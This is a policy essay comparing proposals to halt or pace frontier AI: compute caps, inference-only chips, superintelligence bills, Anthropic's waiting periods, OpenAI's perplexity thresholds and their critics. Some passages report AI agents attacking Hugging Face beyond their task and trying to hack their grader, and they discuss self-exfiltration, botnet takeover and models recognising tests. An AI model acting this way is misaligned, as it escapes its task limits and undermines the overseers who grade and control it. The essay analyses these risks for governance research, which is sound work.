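If the treaty also cuts the effort that goes into algorithms to a tenth, and the rate of progress falls in proportion, log(r) also falls to a tenth. Methods that would have improved threefold in a year then improve by only about 12%, and the cap lasts about 57 years. This may overstate the treaty's effect, because many teams look for the same improvements at once, and losing most of them might slow the field by less. If progress instead varied with the square root of effort, the same cut would leave about a third of the original pace, and the cap would last 18 years.

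| Yearly gain before the cut | Years at full effort | Years at 10% effort, proportional | Years at 10% effort, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 | 57 | 18 |
| 6 times | 3.5 | 35 | 11 |
| 60 times | 1.5 | 15 | 5 |

These figures strongly support some limit on research if the halt is meant to last decades. Without a limit on research, a cap at this level would probably fail within a few years unless states kept lowering it.

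The figures are also based on steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at once. Another such discovery might come with little warning. A new approach to AI that needed far less computation than today's neural networks would make the cap ineffective.

Developers would still have their frontier models, so it is also too simple to assume that they start from nothing. A violator could try to improve one of those models. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training addresses this, but better algorithms would weaken that limit too. "Effort" also has to include the work of AI systems. If companies could run existing models as researchers on every chip the treaty leaves in use, sending human researchers home might not reduce the effort to a tenth.

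Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that past gains depended on ever larger training runs. If so, the cap would stay effective for longer, and states would have less need to police ideas.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a proposal to halt frontier AI by changing which chips are made. Three of them, Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday, summarised it in an op-ed that Mint published as *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (2026). States would end production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models quickly but are impractical for training new ones. States would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available.

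Holliday, a philosopher, told Nautilus that training requires certain operations that an inference-only chip would restrict. The restriction would apply whether a person or an AI system did the training, so it would also block recursive self-improvement by training new models. One version of the chip goes further and builds a single model's design and weights (the numbers it has learned) into the circuits. Customers have had little reason to buy such chips while better models appear every few months. A pause would make these chips more attractive because the built-in model would stay up to date.

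Chips of this kind exist for small models. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites one by Taalas that runs Llama 3.1 8B, along with a report that the chipmaker AMD bought Taalas in August 2026. A model with 8 billion parameters is small by current standards, so this chip does not show that manufacturers could do the same for a frontier model at an acceptable price.

The plan relies on the narrow supply chain for chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Fithian suggests counting existing chips through purchase and tax records, because businesses normally deduct the cost of expensive computers. He also points out that a cheat would have to hide an enormous operation, since advancing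 the frontier takes over 100,000 chips running for months. He says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

Eichengreen and colleagues conclude that a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling every year, the computation needed to train a given model would fall almost 60,000-fold in ten years. A training run a hundred times larger than Astra's would then shrink to less than 10^24 FLOP, or about ten days' work for 1,000 H100s. Someone violating the pause would no longer need a data centre the size of Stargate, the Texas site where OpenAI trained Astra.

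A decade-long pause is therefore plausible only if progress in algorithms slows sharply. The pause itself might slow that progress, because researchers need training chips to test new training methods. But inference-only chips could still run large numbers of AI systems that search for better algorithms. The proposal also allows for "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training chips for declared and transparent work under international control. Without some limit on what they could study, they might produce algorithmic improvements that would shorten the pause.

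States would also have to supervise existing chips until replacements arrived. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* examines how to be confident that machines supposedly serving customers are not secretly training a model. The post lists standards that would suffice, such as a method that accounts for more than 95% of a machine's computation, or a complete wipe of its memory every few minutes. According to the post, no known demonstration had yet met any of them. Fithian agrees that the tools need more time, but thinks the size of a frontier training run partly makes up for their weakness.

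The supply-chain chokepoint is weaker if China stays out. The head of the Chinese company Alibaba has said it is training its next generation of Qwen models on chips of its own design, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Fithian says China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still buys other components abroad, so outsiders could slow it down more easily than stop it. The proposal assumes that, for the full ten years, both the United States and China want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused.

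Eichengreen and colleagues also say that policymakers may lack the patience to keep cooperating, and that companies that own the approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulate them. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. But the chip-based approach has support outside the group. In November 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger, founder of the organisation Evitable, argued in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that people can stop AI but need to target the chips.

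### Bills to ban superintelligence

Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bans that would start in their own countries. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates the bill's introduction to 3 September 2026, but The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* dates the formal introduction to 23 September in the Senate and 24 September in the House.

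The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying ASI. It covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. The second category includes AI that could overthrow the federal government, according to the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Casar stressed at the launch that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

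A temporary pause would apply to less extreme systems. Under the House version, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model that took at least 10^25 operations to train, and companies could not deploy such models unless they had already released them. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that did so.

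The threshold is ten times MIRI's and one-fiftieth of the estimate for Astra used above. At a threefold yearly gain, developers below the threshold could match Astra in about three and a half years, although the head of the department would adjust it every year. The pause also depends on domestic rules and could end long before anyone solves alignment. Internationally, the bill makes it American policy to seek agreements and use export controls against ASI.

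The British bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, came from the non-profit ControlAI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. It would ban developing, deploying and operating ASI, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent human authorities. The government would monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system, and would have to promote an international ban.

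Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing the path to superintelligence would not reduce the threat of extinction. He wants other AI development to continue for the sake of defence and competitiveness. His proposal is therefore much narrower than a halt, and more of its effect would depend on how it treats the precursors to superintelligence. If officials restricted only systems that were clearly close to superintelligence, they would have to recognise the danger in advance, and the case for stopping now rests on the claim that nobody can do this.

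Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government called it the wrong approach. Private member's bills like this one rarely pass without government help. Parliament scheduled its second reading, the first main debate, for 13 November 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as unlikely to progress much further.

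The American bill went to one committee in each chamber. If the outgoing Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and they will then have more allies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but that their plans for AI are still unclear. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", could veto it, and Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him.

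By early December, Congress had turned its attention to measures that stop short of a ban. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Under these bills, a developer could keep building stronger systems unless the regulator found them dangerous.

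## The case against a halt: slower development, or no international limits

Many opponents of a halt agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Some run companies whose research a halt would stop, and they want development to continue more slowly and under closer supervision. They differ from supporters of a halt mainly over how much time safety work needs. Other opponents think a halt would make AI more dangerous, or that governments should prepare for AI's harms instead of restricting what developers build.

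### Slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published in July. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Training and technical progress would continue.

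Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet.

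He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners called for one. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend the time on alignment.

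His plan began with outside evaluators, who would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, for which they might need antitrust waivers, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

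On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project quotes them at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026):

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models. The government could block public releases, internal use and training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
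- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- The government could block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

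The point about authoritarian states is a strong argument against a pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one against the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which would bind China too. The loss of AI's benefits is a stronger objection the longer a halt lasts. The central disagreement is therefore over whether developers can make AI safe in the extra time that pacing would give them. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland expects that making the risks very small would require many years of slower development.

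Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If American companies slowed down by a year or two and Chinese companies did not, the lead would disappear. Amodei hopes to prevent this with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and he supports three bills on the subject. His plan therefore depends on the controls holding China back or on China agreeing to slow down as well.

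Anthropic has begun with smaller steps. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future models, except in safety research. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. During the delay, staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This shows that a company can use extra time well, though fixing security holes is a more familiar task than alignment. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

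### OpenAI's proposed limits

Within hours of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. Amodei wants to limit how fast AI improves, and Altman and Brockman also want to limit how far it gets ahead of people. They argue that humans may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if its developers have aligned it perfectly. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow.

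They would also require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They favour setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take text that the model did not see in training and average its errors:

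L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, assuming natural logarithms. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

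Pachocki published approximate values for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code. The conversions to perplexity below assume that he used natural logarithms.

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
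| Expected next window | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Transformative but unknown |

A limit on perplexity would also cover gains from better pretraining methods, which a cap on computation would not, as a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The commenter was unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than computation alone.

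However, perplexity does not measure improvements that developers make after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system.

Companies also use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is only 0.08, about the same as the gap between the recent model in the table and the window where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities, so a small error in converting one company's figures into another's could put the limit a whole generation too high. It is also unclear how much a further small gain would add to a model's abilities, because nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

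Even with accurate figures, developers could not predict what a new model would be able to do. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which values. Supporters of a halt make the same point, that developers cannot identify where AI becomes dangerous before they reach it.

Pachocki proposes a first limit that developers would not cross until they had made a concrete improvement in monitoring, such as a successor to current methods that monitor a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety work probably could not keep up if developers let pretraining accelerate unchecked. If every developer accepted a limit near today's frontier and nobody achieved the improvement, pretraining of stronger models would stop. Amodei's fifth principle could have the same effect in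 the United States if regulators set the thresholds low enough and demanded convincing evidence of safety. But Altman and Brockman leave open where the first limit would be and who would enforce it.

### The charge that pacing is too weak

Amodei's waiting period drew the most precise criticism because its effect is easier to estimate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because a company continues its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

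Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small updates. Lifland stresses that his estimates are very uncertain. His estimates and Gould and Bostock's also rely on the same project's modelling, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

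A simple calculation shows how the effect of a wait depends on the speed of progress. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, and that capability C grows in proportion to the capability of the model that does the work. With a wait of w days, researchers always use a model that is w days old, so

dC/dt = k × C(t − w)

where k is the growth rate without a wait. Capability then grows at a lower rate g, given by

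g = k × e^(−g × w)

The table shows how many days capability would take to double.

| No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 129 | 157 | 172 |
| 30 | 39 | 60 | 72 |
| 15 | 23 | 41 | 51 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait makes little difference if capability doubles every four months. A 60-day wait halves the speed of progress if capability would otherwise double every month, and slows faster progress even more. This calculation leaves out human researchers and the supply of chips, so it isn't a forecast, but it supports Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. However, a rule that has most of its effect once progress is extremely fast gains little time before then, and Amodei wants to gain a year or two.

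Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says the proposals would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports his comments alongside those of two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield. They object to approving models case by case because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so companies could continue to take dangerous risks with official approval. Lifland prefers to cap the computation companies use for AI research and development.

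The mathematician Olle Häggström argues that developers should stop rather than slow down. He compares them to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The analogy is persuasive if developers have no idea where the danger begins, but driving slowly has some value if they can detect warning signs in time, which Amodei's tests and evaluators are meant to provide.

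Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will work for them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft that contained none of the essay's recommendations. Common Dreams describes that draft as overriding some state AI laws and letting the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm is imminent. Amodei now says federal law should set a minimum standard and that passing his principles will be one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's response to an actual bill will be a better test of its commitment than the essay.

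Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. This plan incorporates part of Amodei's argument about authoritarian states, and the United States could reverse the pause before it lost its lead.

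### Whether a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose, who then led interpretability research at the open research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would increase the danger. She thought alignment researchers learn mainly by testing ideas on real models and correcting their mistakes. During a pause they could test only on models no better than GPT-4. She pointed to the years before large language models, when researchers had little besides theory and, in her view, made poor progress.

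This argument is weaker for current models. Amodei agrees with Belrose about the models of 2023 but thinks researchers can learn enough from today's models to make extra time valuable. Researchers could keep studying those models under a halt. Stronger models might have problems that nobody can find in current ones, but they may also be harder to study. Pachocki expects the next generation to be better at recognising tests and harder to audit with existing methods. Belrose's argument would become stronger again if researchers ran out of useful experiments on existing models, but there is no sign that they have.

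Belrose also argued that a pause would drive research underground or to countries with weaker safety rules. This is a strong objection to a pause in one country, because foreign rivals would soon catch up. A treaty covering nearly all large data centres would leave researchers with far fewer places to go. Recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic weaken the assumption that the leading companies are more careful than others, although less scrupulous developers could still do worse.

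Finally, she argued that AI would advance abruptly once a pause ended, because developers would use all at once the chips and ideas that had accumulated in the meantime. Society would then have less time to adapt than if progress had been continuous, and a few AI systems might gain an overwhelming advantage.

Events since 2023 have not refuted this argument. Lifland's estimate of the effect of Anthropic's delay illustrates part of the mechanism. The company postponed pretraining by six weeks but continued its research. In his model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. A company that stops training but keeps looking for better methods can apparently make up most of the lost time.

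Later proposals try to prevent such a jump by limiting what accumulates during a halt. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues limits research and chip production, while Eichengreen and colleagues propose inference-only chips. States could also lift either halt gradually. These measures answer Belrose's argument better than the short pauses that campaigners discussed in 2023, but they require governments to control much more.

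### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI that the case for a halt depends on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. New methods may appear quickly, but companies have to turn them into products, and organisations have to change how they work to use those products well. Safety rules slow adoption further in fields such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

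They also doubt that greater intelligence would automatically give an AI system power over people. Operators can limit what a system can access, monitor its actions and audit its work, as they do with other complex technology. On this view, the safety of AI depends heavily on where and how people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call policies that limit who can develop or obtain powerful AI "nonproliferation". They think such policies will become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. These policies would also leave AI in the hands of a few organisations, whose failures could then affect everyone.

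Some opponents of a halt prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. An AI system asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. Email filters and other defences can screen for fraud directly, whichever model wrote the message. Governments can also improve cybersecurity and public health without first settling how dangerous AI will become.

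Resilience is valuable under every forecast, including those of people who want a halt. But it could replace a halt only if society would survive its first serious failure and learn from it, and supporters of a halt fear a failure from which nobody could recover.

The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. It began in a test at OpenAI, before any customer had adopted the agents for that purpose, so the slow spread of products gave no protection. But Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. AI companies, where recursive self-improvement would occur, have adopted their own tools faster than a general account of slow adoption would suggest. Still, this speedup does not show that progress will outrun all human control.

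### Concentrated power

To enforce a ban on AI research, governments have to inspect what people do with their computers and punish those who refuse to cooperate. As the rules extend to smaller machines, more people come under surveillance. Officials could use the same powers against political opponents or the competitors of companies they favour.

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a version of this objection to Amodei's milder plan. He complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but does not explain how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects that only the largest laboratories could afford enough lawyers to influence the rules, and that they would use those rules to keep out newcomers. Altman and Brockman likewise value competition partly because it helps prevent concentration of power.

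Scher and colleagues reply that the present race carries more risk of such abuse than their treaty would. The first state or company to build a controllable superintelligence might gain far more power than any inspector, and if the developer lost control, the AI system would have that power instead. Their draft also gives the United States and China a veto over the international body, and the AI Futures Project's Plan A has no global regulator.

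These safeguards protect states from one another better than they protect citizens from their own governments. A Chinese veto, for example, does not help an American researcher whom the American authorities wrongly accuse of forbidden work. Courts, public records and narrow search powers could help, but they are least likely to exist in the countries that most need them.

A halt could also entrench the companies that already have frontier models, since they could keep selling access while newcomers could not train rivals. Price regulation or compulsory licensing might limit their profits, but would give the state still more control over the industry. These drawbacks would be easier to accept for a halt of a few years than for one that lasts decades and has to cover ever smaller computers.

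## What separates a halt now from a later agreement

Anyone who wants states to wait for AI before they restrict AI research has to explain what the AI would be used to do. Yudkowsky's argument that no "weak" pivotal act exists, which *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes at length, is a demanding test of any such explanation.

### Three conditions for a plan that needs AI

Yudkowsky was explaining why nobody had named a safe use of AGI that would also be decisive. A plan of that kind would have to meet three conditions at once:

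- The AI is so weak that it is safe even if something goes wrong with its goals.
- The result stops every other AGI from destroying the world a year later.
- People cannot get the same result today without the AI.

He claimed that nothing meets all three, because an AI that could stop every other developer would be too powerful to be safe. His example of a weak plan was to have OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 post on Twitter, giving scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thought this would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

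Of the four respondents in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* who commented on this claim, three agreed with qualifications, one of which concerned cooperation. The fourth disagreed and suggested that the solution might be engineering that needs no broadly capable, autonomous AI, or perhaps no AI at all. But if people can end the danger without AI, they can start now, so this answer is no reason to wait.

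### What AI would have to change

If the United States and China could agree on a research ban and enforce it today, they would have no reason to wait for AI to help, and any delay would only give developers time to build more capable systems. If they can't, supporters of waiting have to say what is missing and show that a weak AI could supply it.

A treaty has an advantage over the plans Yudkowsky had in mind because the power to stop other developers comes from states rather than from the AI. States already have police forces, export controls and armies, so the AI has to provide only what they lack. A breathalyser cannot stop a drunk driver, but it lets the police enforce the law without guessing who is drunk. Similarly, an AI too weak to stop other developers itself could, in principle, make a strong treaty possible.

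Inspection is the best candidate for the missing part. An AI that reads a rival's code and reports only violations needs to read well, but it doesn't need to outwit anyone or act in the world. People could also check some kinds of AI work themselves, even if nobody fully trusted the AI. Yudkowsky also claimed that no output humans can check is powerful enough to save the world, but one DeepMind respondent disagreed, arguing that checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, lawyers on both sides can read a treaty clause an AI drafted, although they might miss a clever loophole.

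It is harder to see how a weak AI would convince governments that the danger is real. The most persuasive evidence would probably be an AI that did something alarming, and an AI able to do that may not be weak. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that such a warning helps only if humanity survives it. They suggest that researchers build harmless demonstrations of dangerous abilities instead. Researchers can already do this with existing models, so the need for demonstrations is no reason to wait for better models.

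A government might also understand the danger and still prefer to race because it expects to win. Yudkowsky made the general point that some actors do not want the problem solved and are roughly as capable as the people trying to solve it. An AI that could overcome a major government's resistance, by manipulation or by force, would be far too powerful to count as weak. Barnett and Scher call broad support from key decision-makers the most difficult hurdle. If they are right, the main thing missing is political will. Better AI would help with that only indirectly, and a change of government might help more.

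The job also gets harder while states wait. Inspectors would have better tools in two years, but developers would know more efficient methods and more people would have capable models. Waiting for better inspection therefore makes sense only if inspection improves faster than the means of evading it. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how far AI could spread before a worldwide shutdown became infeasible.

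### Six possible dividing lines

If halting now and agreeing later are two kinds of plan, some feature should distinguish them. Timing is the obvious one, but the proposals also differ in how they use AI labour, how many actors they involve, how broad the ban is, whether they end the danger or postpone it, and how they would finish.

The starting date is a poor guide to how a halt now differs from a later agreement. MIRI's draft treaty begins with transparency measures that halt nothing, and the hardwired pause has to wait for factories to change what they make. A controlled takeoff relies more on future AI than either of them, yet it starts with physical control of chips as soon as possible. What "now" means also changes over time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recalls a 2023 open letter that asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training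 of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. An immediate pause today would leave much more capable models in use. How capable AI is when development stops therefore matters more than the date.

Both kinds of plan can use AI labour. A halt leaves existing models in service, so diplomats and inspectors could use them from the first day. A more useful distinction is whether a plan depends on AI that nobody has built yet. A controlled takeoff depends on such AI in its later stages. Critch's "AI immune system" probably does too, because nobody knows how to build a reliable detector of rogue AI.

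Many legislatures, agencies and inspectors would have to carry out either a halt now or a later agreement, so the two don't differ by the number of actors involved, as a pivotal act and a pivotal process do.

A rule's breadth is also independent of its timing. States could adopt a narrow rule now or a sweeping halt in ten years. Amodei's waiting period is a narrow rule that he wants soon. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls recursive self-improvement a broad spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He wants the law to draw a line between these extremes, and a waiting period would do this by restricting how companies use their newest models.

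Restraining developers is not enough to end the danger. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to restrain development from the abilities to build new capabilities safely and to judge how risky they are. A halt directly provides only restraint. Barnett and Scher accept this, and list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of the halt they favour. A research ban with excellent AI inspectors has the same limitation. It might last longer than a ban without them, but the danger would return if inspection stopped before anyone had learned to build safe systems. The controlled takeoff and Critch's immune system are the plans that aim to end the danger lastingly, though Critch only assumed for the sake of argument that his would work.

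Finally, a plan can end on a date or when some condition holds. Holliday told Nautilus that the hardwired pause might last ten years. A date is easy to check, but AI may not be safe by then. MIRI's draft ties the end of the halt to progress in safety. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods", so methods that experts could show to be safe would be grounds for lifting the halt. But somebody has to judge when the condition holds, and states eager to resume may be too quick to decide that it does. Anthropic's delay to its next training run has the same weakness on a small scale. The Straits Times reports that the company will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, so the company that gains most from resuming makes the decision.

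The table applies these criteria to five proposals. The entries are judgements about what each proposal contains, and the proposals' supporters might dispute some of them.

| Criterion | MIRI draft | Hardwired pause | Amodei's waiting period | Controlled takeoff | Critch's process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Now, in stages | Now, as new chips replace old ones | Now at Anthropic; proposed for US law | First steps now, limits for about a decade | Any time |
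| Needs AI that nobody has built yet | No | No | No | Yes, in later stages | Probably, to detect rogue AI |
| Actors | Nearly all states | United States, China and chip suppliers | One company, then one country | United States, China and several companies | Many states and companies |
| Breadth | Large training runs, chips and some research | Training of new frontier models | Use of new models to improve later ones | All frontier development, slowed | Rogue AI systems |
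| Ends or postpones the danger | Postpones, perhaps for decades | Postpones for about a decade | Postpones by months | Meant to end it | Meant to end it |
| Exit | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Roughly a fixed date | After 60 to 90 days for each model | Superintelligence under agreed rules | None stated |

No single row of the table cleanly separates the halts from the other proposals. The MIRI draft and the hardwired pause are the only two halts, and they match on timing, on not needing new AI and on postponing the danger. But Amodei's waiting period matches them on all three, and he opposes a halt. The MIRI draft matches Critch's proposal on the number of actors, and the two halts have different exit conditions.

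A simpler and better test is whether frontier models keep getting more capable while the plan is in force. Under the MIRI draft and the hardwired pause, they should not, apart from whatever better algorithms add. Under a waiting period or a controlled takeoff, they do. Amodei promised in September that progress "will still seem fast". Critch's process leaves the matter open, because the immune system targets AI that has gone rogue and does not specify what developers may build. This test separates halts from other plans, but only because it nearly repeats the definition of a halt. It does not distinguish a halt now from a halt in five years, which differ in how capable the models are when they stop improving.

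### The Off Switch

Barnett and Scher's proposal from May 2025 is the hardest to classify, because states would prepare for a halt now but decide later whether to carry it out. They want states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide. Barnett and Scher favour a halt themselves, but they saw too little political will for one, so they mainly asked that humanity "preserve the option to halt".

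They argue that building the switch doesn't commit anyone to using it, and that governments need not agree about how dangerous AI is. A government worried about terrorists but not about rogue AI would want much of the same monitoring. The switch could also have several settings that stop different activities for different lengths of time. A minimal version might work only within the United States. The full version would be under a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states.

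If states used the switch in an emergency, they would first contain the immediate threat, such as a misaligned AI that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. A pause of months or years would then give them time to prepare a moratorium that could last for decades. They could also skip the emergency stage and halt before anything went wrong.

The Off Switch shares features with both a halt now and a later agreement on most of the distinctions above. States would start building the switch now and stop development later. They need no new AI to build it, but if they used it in 2028, that year's AI systems could help with enforcement. One country or many could begin. States would decide how broad the ban is when they use the switch. Barnett and Scher's halt would last until the field had justified confidence that progress could resume without catastrophic risk, which is close to the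 exit condition in MIRI's draft.

The case is hard because the switch separates the ability to halt from the decision to halt. Once it existed, states would lack only the will to halt, and could no longer say they had to wait for AI to provide the means. But until they used it, developers would keep building stronger models, and the world would run the same risk as under a plan to wait. If states later decided to halt, the switch would save them the months or years it would otherwise take to set up inspections.

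The switch then helps only if states use it in time. Barnett and Scher write that if states act too late, "humanity loses", while false alarms could also be harmful. They call for research on which capabilities are most worrying, continuous monitoring of AI systems for those capabilities, and forecasts of when they will appear. But the main argument for an immediate halt is that nobody can tell in advance where the danger begins, so a state that accepts it has little reason to wait.

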